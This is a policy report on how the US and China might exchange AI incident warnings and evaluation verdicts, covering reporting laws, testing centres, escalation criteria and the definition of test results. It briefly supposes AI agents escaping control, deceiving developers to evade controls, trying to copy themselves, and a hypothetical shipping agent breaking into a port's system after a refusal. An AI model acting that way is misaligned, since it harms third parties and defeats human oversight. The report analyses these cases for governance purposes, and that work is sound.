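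In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol, and Li took both calls. Milley could offer this reassurance without describing American forces, though he revealed that Washington knew something about Chinese fears.

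The hotline between Washington and Moscow began as a teleprinter, which, unlike a telephone, can deliver a message even if the other side does not want to talk. If the incident channel worked this way, Beijing could receive a warning about an escaped agent and decide later whether to answer. But if an American AI system attacked Chinese hospitals, an unanswered message would not help Beijing find out whether anyone had ordered the attack.

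### When companies hold the information

A War on the Rocks article treats the incident channel as a voluntary confidence-building measure that makes rivals more transparent to each other, not as arms control. By that standard, the channel only has to be better than sharing nothing. The article adds that when a country abandons an agreed practice, others may get an early warning of trouble. Its example is not very encouraging, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine when it announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

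Governments ran the Cold War exchanges, while private companies develop most frontier AI, as Lawfare points out. An admiral who promised to keep his ships at a distance could order them to stay away and read their logs, but an American official who promises Beijing an account of an AI accident has to get it from the company. The naval reviews and the test in Nevada brought together people who did the same job. The AI equivalent would bring together engineers from OpenAI and DeepSeek, but their employers compete for customers and would worry about lawsuits.

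AI changes quickly, which makes some of the older methods less useful. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same, so one exchange of data could improve estimates of Soviet tests for years. Evaluators who calibrated their AI tests with a public model would have to recalibrate whenever they changed the tests or learned better elicitation. Even the 150-kiloton limit lost some of its importance over the 14 years before ratification, partly because more accurate missiles reduced the need for very large warheads. If Chinese models are about eight months behind, as CAISI estimates, an ability that is new in America could appear in a Chinese model before the next annual review, so American and Chinese experts would have to meet more often than the two navies did.

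Four cases cannot show how often such exchanges succeed. These are well known because they lasted for years or failed in public, while talks that collapsed at the first meeting or remain secret leave historians little to study. Even if the four had been chosen at random and all had succeeded, which is not so, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of just under half. The cases are more useful for testing sweeping claims. The Nevada test is a counterexample to the claim that rivals can never measure anything at a secret site without exposing a weapon's design, at least as far as published accounts show. The refused call in 2023 shows that a working line does not guarantee that the other side will take a call.

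The Cold War evidence also comes from a different pair of countries. Chinese leaders' response to earlier American calls is probably a better guide to whether they will answer when an AI system causes a crisis, and that record is not reassuring.

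## Whether either government has results and reports to pass on

The US government can warn China about an escaped AI agent only if the developer, the victim or someone else has told US officials about it. In the United States, such reporting depends mostly on state laws and companies' willingness to report voluntarily. China requires faster reporting, but it wrote its rules for network failures and forbidden content.

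### What American developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Few events qualify, and Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is that developers may have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if no harm follows. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably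 have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the same office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Such a summary could cover a model like Northgate's before its release. The office may pass reports to the federal government after weighing the risk to trade secrets and national security. From 2027 it has to publish a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information on incidents, which Beijing will be able to read without using the channel.

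New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, so the records could end up with three state governments, which do not conduct foreign policy.

There is no federal equivalent. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Members of Congress have proposed several reporting duties, but none had become law by the end of November:

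- The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it leaves out anything that happens during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model.
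- Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe. The new version would also require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors.
- A House bill from June would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This would give Washington verdicts as well as incidents.
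- Anthropic has drafted a bill under which developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for such bills, but Trump would still have to sign them. His new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to him, and its charter reportedly covers whether laboratories should have to report hacking incidents to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The administration therefore offered to warn Beijing about incidents before it had decided whether American companies must report them to the US government.

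### The American testing centre

The US centre that tests advanced models has stopped publishing its reports on them, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, previously called CAISI, was recently renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs both. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

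CAISSI can recommend changes to a model but cannot stop its release, and developers submit models voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June directs agencies to set up a scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. A bill introduced in November would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release.

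The June order also creates an obstacle to sharing verdicts. It sets up a benchmark for cyber abilities and keeps it secret because, as Asia Society explains, publishing the thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. To tell Beijing the threshold in words, as Washington does in the Northgate example, officials would first have to declassify at least a rough description of it. If they said only that an American model had crossed a secret threshold, Chinese officials would worry but wouldn't know what to protect.

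Some of the US government's most sensitive evaluation results are on nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may still be one of the easier subjects for an early exchange. A finding that a model can help terrorists with a radiological weapon could be worth sharing even if the test questions stay secret for decades.

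### What Chinese agencies would hear

China's general rules on network incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines than California's. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident to the authorities within one hour, and most other companies must report it within four hours to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Serious incidents include leaks of more than a million people's personal data and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Under separate 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that finds its public service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and tell the regulator.

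Under these rules, Beijing would learn early of damage to a Chinese network. The rules don't clearly require a laboratory to report that an unreleased model deceived staff or tried to copy itself, if the model did no damage outside the laboratory. Chinese officials may therefore know little about the incidents that would most interest American safety researchers.

News that does reach the internet regulator probably reaches senior leaders quickly. According to Asia Society, the commission that oversees the regulator includes Cai Qi, effectively Xi's chief of staff. The foreign ministry, which represents China in international AI talks, lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the agencies that would hold the details. A Chinese diplomat on the incident channel might therefore know less about an accident than officials in another ministry who never speak to Americans.

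Chinese companies need the internet regulator's clearance to launch a generative AI service to the public, and developers of the underlying language models have to go through a security assessment. The US government has no such compulsory check, but the Chinese assessment deals mostly with forbidden political content, discrimination and similar problems. It was not designed to test whether a model could hack a water utility, and it doesn't normally cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

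Several Chinese institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, can test for more dangerous abilities. Asia Society doubts that they have the close ties to developers and security agencies that would let them test unreleased models under secure conditions, as CAISI can. Another candidate, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been under American export restrictions since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner.

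The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, unveiled in February 2025 with the support of the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua. Despite a name that suggests a counterpart to CAISI, the association does not test models itself, though several of its members do. It also cannot order a company to hand over a model. Asia Society thinks talks with Washington could push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few of the members that already do it and give them more authority. For now, an American official who wanted a Chinese assessment of an unreleased model would have no obvious institution to ask.

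### Would companies report less?

If test results went to Beijing, developers might submit fewer models for testing, and they might also report fewer incidents. Nobody seems to have measured this effect among AI companies, but Microsoft's treatment of software flaws is a close comparison.

Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies, some of them Chinese, early notice of flaws so they can protect their customers. In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, and Microsoft blamed groups linked to China. The next month it said that companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government would no longer get sample attack code, only a general written description released at the same time as the fix. Microsoft made this change even though nobody has shown publicly that the hackers learned of the flaws through the programme.

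Confidentiality may have helped increase incident reporting in Denmark. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report mistakes, protected them from punishment and made it an offence to reveal who had reported. They filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Because the law changed several things at once, it is impossible to say how much confidentiality contributed. AI companies also worry less about punishment of individual staff than about competitors and lawsuits.

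Suppose Northgate has ten incidents in a year. The law requires it to report two, and it volunteers the other eight because it trusts CAISSI. If it hears that summaries go to Beijing and volunteers only four, Washington learns of six incidents instead of ten. If officials then pass on three of those six, Washington will have lost four reports by sharing three. A wider legal duty to report would help, but Northgate would still decide whether an event met the definition of a reportable incident. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, and have the least incentive to report it.

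Asking for the developer's consent before sending anything abroad would preserve trust, but it would let Northgate block the most embarrassing reports, which may be the most useful. As a compromise, the government could ask for consent to share summaries written to help others learn, but send alerts without it when people in the other country are in danger. Northgate could still have a few hours to point out trade secrets before an alert goes out.

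American officials could also write a government-only summary for named officials in Beijing, with none of the company's own text. They would probably need clear rules about what it could contain, because American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. But Washington could not stop the named officials from passing the summary on.

Congress has written partial protections before. A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure exempts companies' reports from public-records requests and prevents regulators from punishing a company solely on the basis of its report. An earlier scheme promised to protect information that infrastructure companies volunteered, but in 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that many companies still feared officials would leak the information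 or use it against them.

Washington would depend less on Northgate's goodwill if it also heard from outside evaluators, as in Anthropic's draft bill, and from whistleblowers and victims. But outside evaluators are not fully independent. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit their access or drop them.

### When to send a warning

The two governments also have to decide which of the incidents they hear about are worth reporting to each other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

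Gomez and colleagues give the most detailed answer. They adapted rules from public health, finance, aviation and other fields into eight criteria, which an official would go through in order. The official would classify the incident as "escalate" if governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, or "discard".

Suppose Northgate's model is now on sale and a shipping company uses it as an agent to book freight. When a Chinese container port refuses to move a ship up the queue, the agent breaks into the port's planning system and moves the ship up. Other ships wait up to nine hours, which costs the port 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Northgate shuts the agent down ten minutes after learning what happened.

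| Criterion | The port incident |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | Yes, once someone compares the port's records with Northgate's |
| 2. Do existing rules exclude the subject, such as military use? | No |
| 3. Did the model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | No, Northgate could stop the agent |
| 4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | Possibly, since agents elsewhere have also worked around a refusal |
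| 5. What harm did it do, and does that reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Economic harm, perhaps level 2 |
| 6. Does containing it require other countries' help? | Yes, the port needs Northgate's logs to find every change |
| 7. Did it do permanent damage that affects other countries? | No |
| 8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that others share? | Yes, the agent might have reached the cranes |

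The result is an alert. If Northgate had tried for three hours and failed to stop the agent, the third criterion would have required immediate escalation, even if the damage had been the same. The port could not tell these two cases apart, because only Northgate would know whether it had lost control.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten real or alleged incidents. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered a response, at which step and on what evidence, then varied some details to see when the answer changed. They rated five incidents "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. But Gomez and colleagues both wrote the criteria and judged the results, so the test is more useful for finding weak points than for estimating how often the criteria are right.

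The severity scale did not work well for harm that builds up from many small events. xAI's Grok produced up to about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented, but each image alone scored low for severity. Gomez and colleagues say that grouping the images raised the case to "escalate". They also say that the case never reached level 4 in any one category of harm. Their assessors seem to have relied on judgment where the scale failed.

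Another problem was harm that has no definite start or end. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that counted this as an incident would be triggered all the time. Gomez and colleagues suggest that governments instead agree on a normal level and react when the number rises unusually fast. This kind of problem fits the regular dialogue between Washington and Beijing better than an emergency line.

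The criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An official who waits for such confirmation may warn the other government too late. The criteria also excluded the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets, because existing AI rules don't cover military systems. If the incident channel didn't cover them either, governments could not use it to report that a drone swarm had malfunctioned.

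The third result was "escalate", for a spying campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic linked the hackers to the Chinese state. The criteria apply whether or not an incident was deliberate, because officials can rarely tell at the start. That makes sense among friendly governments, but between the United States and China it would mean that Washington alerts the government it suspects.

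Even good criteria fail if nobody collects the facts they require. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) gives the example of state-run influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them.

### Comparing three simpler triggers

The triggers that Triolo, Chan and Sisson suggested to VOA are simpler, and they would treat the port incident differently. Triolo's would apply as soon as the agent entered the port's system without permission. Chan's requires serious harm, and a nine-hour delay probably isn't serious enough. Sisson named two categories, research accidents and deliberate attacks. Read literally, they leave out an accident with a product already on sale, though she was sorting incidents rather than drafting a rule.

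Triolo's trigger gives the earliest warning but might produce many messages, because agents may often enter a website they shouldn't without doing any damage. Chan's trigger would produce fewer messages, but some warnings would come only after a hospital had closed. The governments could use both triggers by having technical staff exchange short notices about break-ins and senior officials speak only when the harm was serious.

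Both triggers depend on what each government learns from reports within its own country. The port lost more than 5 million yuan, so it would have to report within an hour. Northgate would probably not have to report to California, because nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion and the agent had not deceived its developer. Beijing could therefore ask Washington about the break-in before any American official had heard of it.

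### What "pass" would have to mean

Verdicts need common definitions even more than incidents do, starting with the word "pass". A model that "passed" a hacking test might have broken into the networks, or it might have been safe enough to release. "Crossed" and "not crossed" avoid this confusion, but the two governments would still have to agree on at least these points:

- Whether evaluators test the bare model or the product with its safeguards on.
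- How much help, time and computing power the model gets, and what "unaided" means.
- How many attempts count as one try.
- Whether success means reaching the goal or also how the model got there.
- Whether the score itself has to reach the threshold, or the bottom of its margin of error.

The number of attempts can reverse a verdict by itself. Suppose that a model has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a network each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. With one attempt per network, it gets into about 20 per cent of them and stays well below a threshold of half. With ten attempts, it gets into

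1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent.

American evaluators who allowed one attempt would report "not crossed", while Chinese evaluators who allowed ten would report "crossed" for the same model.

Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, gave the Associated Press an example of why success is hard to define. An agent asked to book a flight may book the right one but make a serious mistake while doing so, and a test that checks only the booking would miss it. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world, even within the United States.

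OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a common measure that avoids some of these choices. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". If the model gives the correct tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A lower figure is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

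Even comparing perplexity requires common rules, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose an American and a Chinese model give the same passage the same total probability, whose natural logarithm is −160. If the American model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the Chinese model splits it into 80, their perplexities are about 5 and 7.4, although neither predicted the passage better. The evaluators could divide by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a text that neither model had seen in training, and on how much of it should be in Chinese.

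OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests because it doesn't directly show whether a model can attack a water utility. Perplexity is also a precise score that tracks a developer's progress, the kind of information that sanitized sharing is meant to withhold. OpenAI published its own figures despite what it called their "competitive sensitivity", but governments that worry about relative gains may be less willing to share theirs.

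China's AI Safety Governance Framework is public and could be a starting point for common definitions. The 2025 version covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and grades risks by level. If the American thresholds stay classified, Chinese evaluators cannot compare their own with them. The two governments could write a separate, cruder threshold for the channel, such as a model breaking into half of a set of small mock utilities with ten attempts at each. CAISI would then have to run that test in addition to its classified ones, on a budget of $10 million a year.
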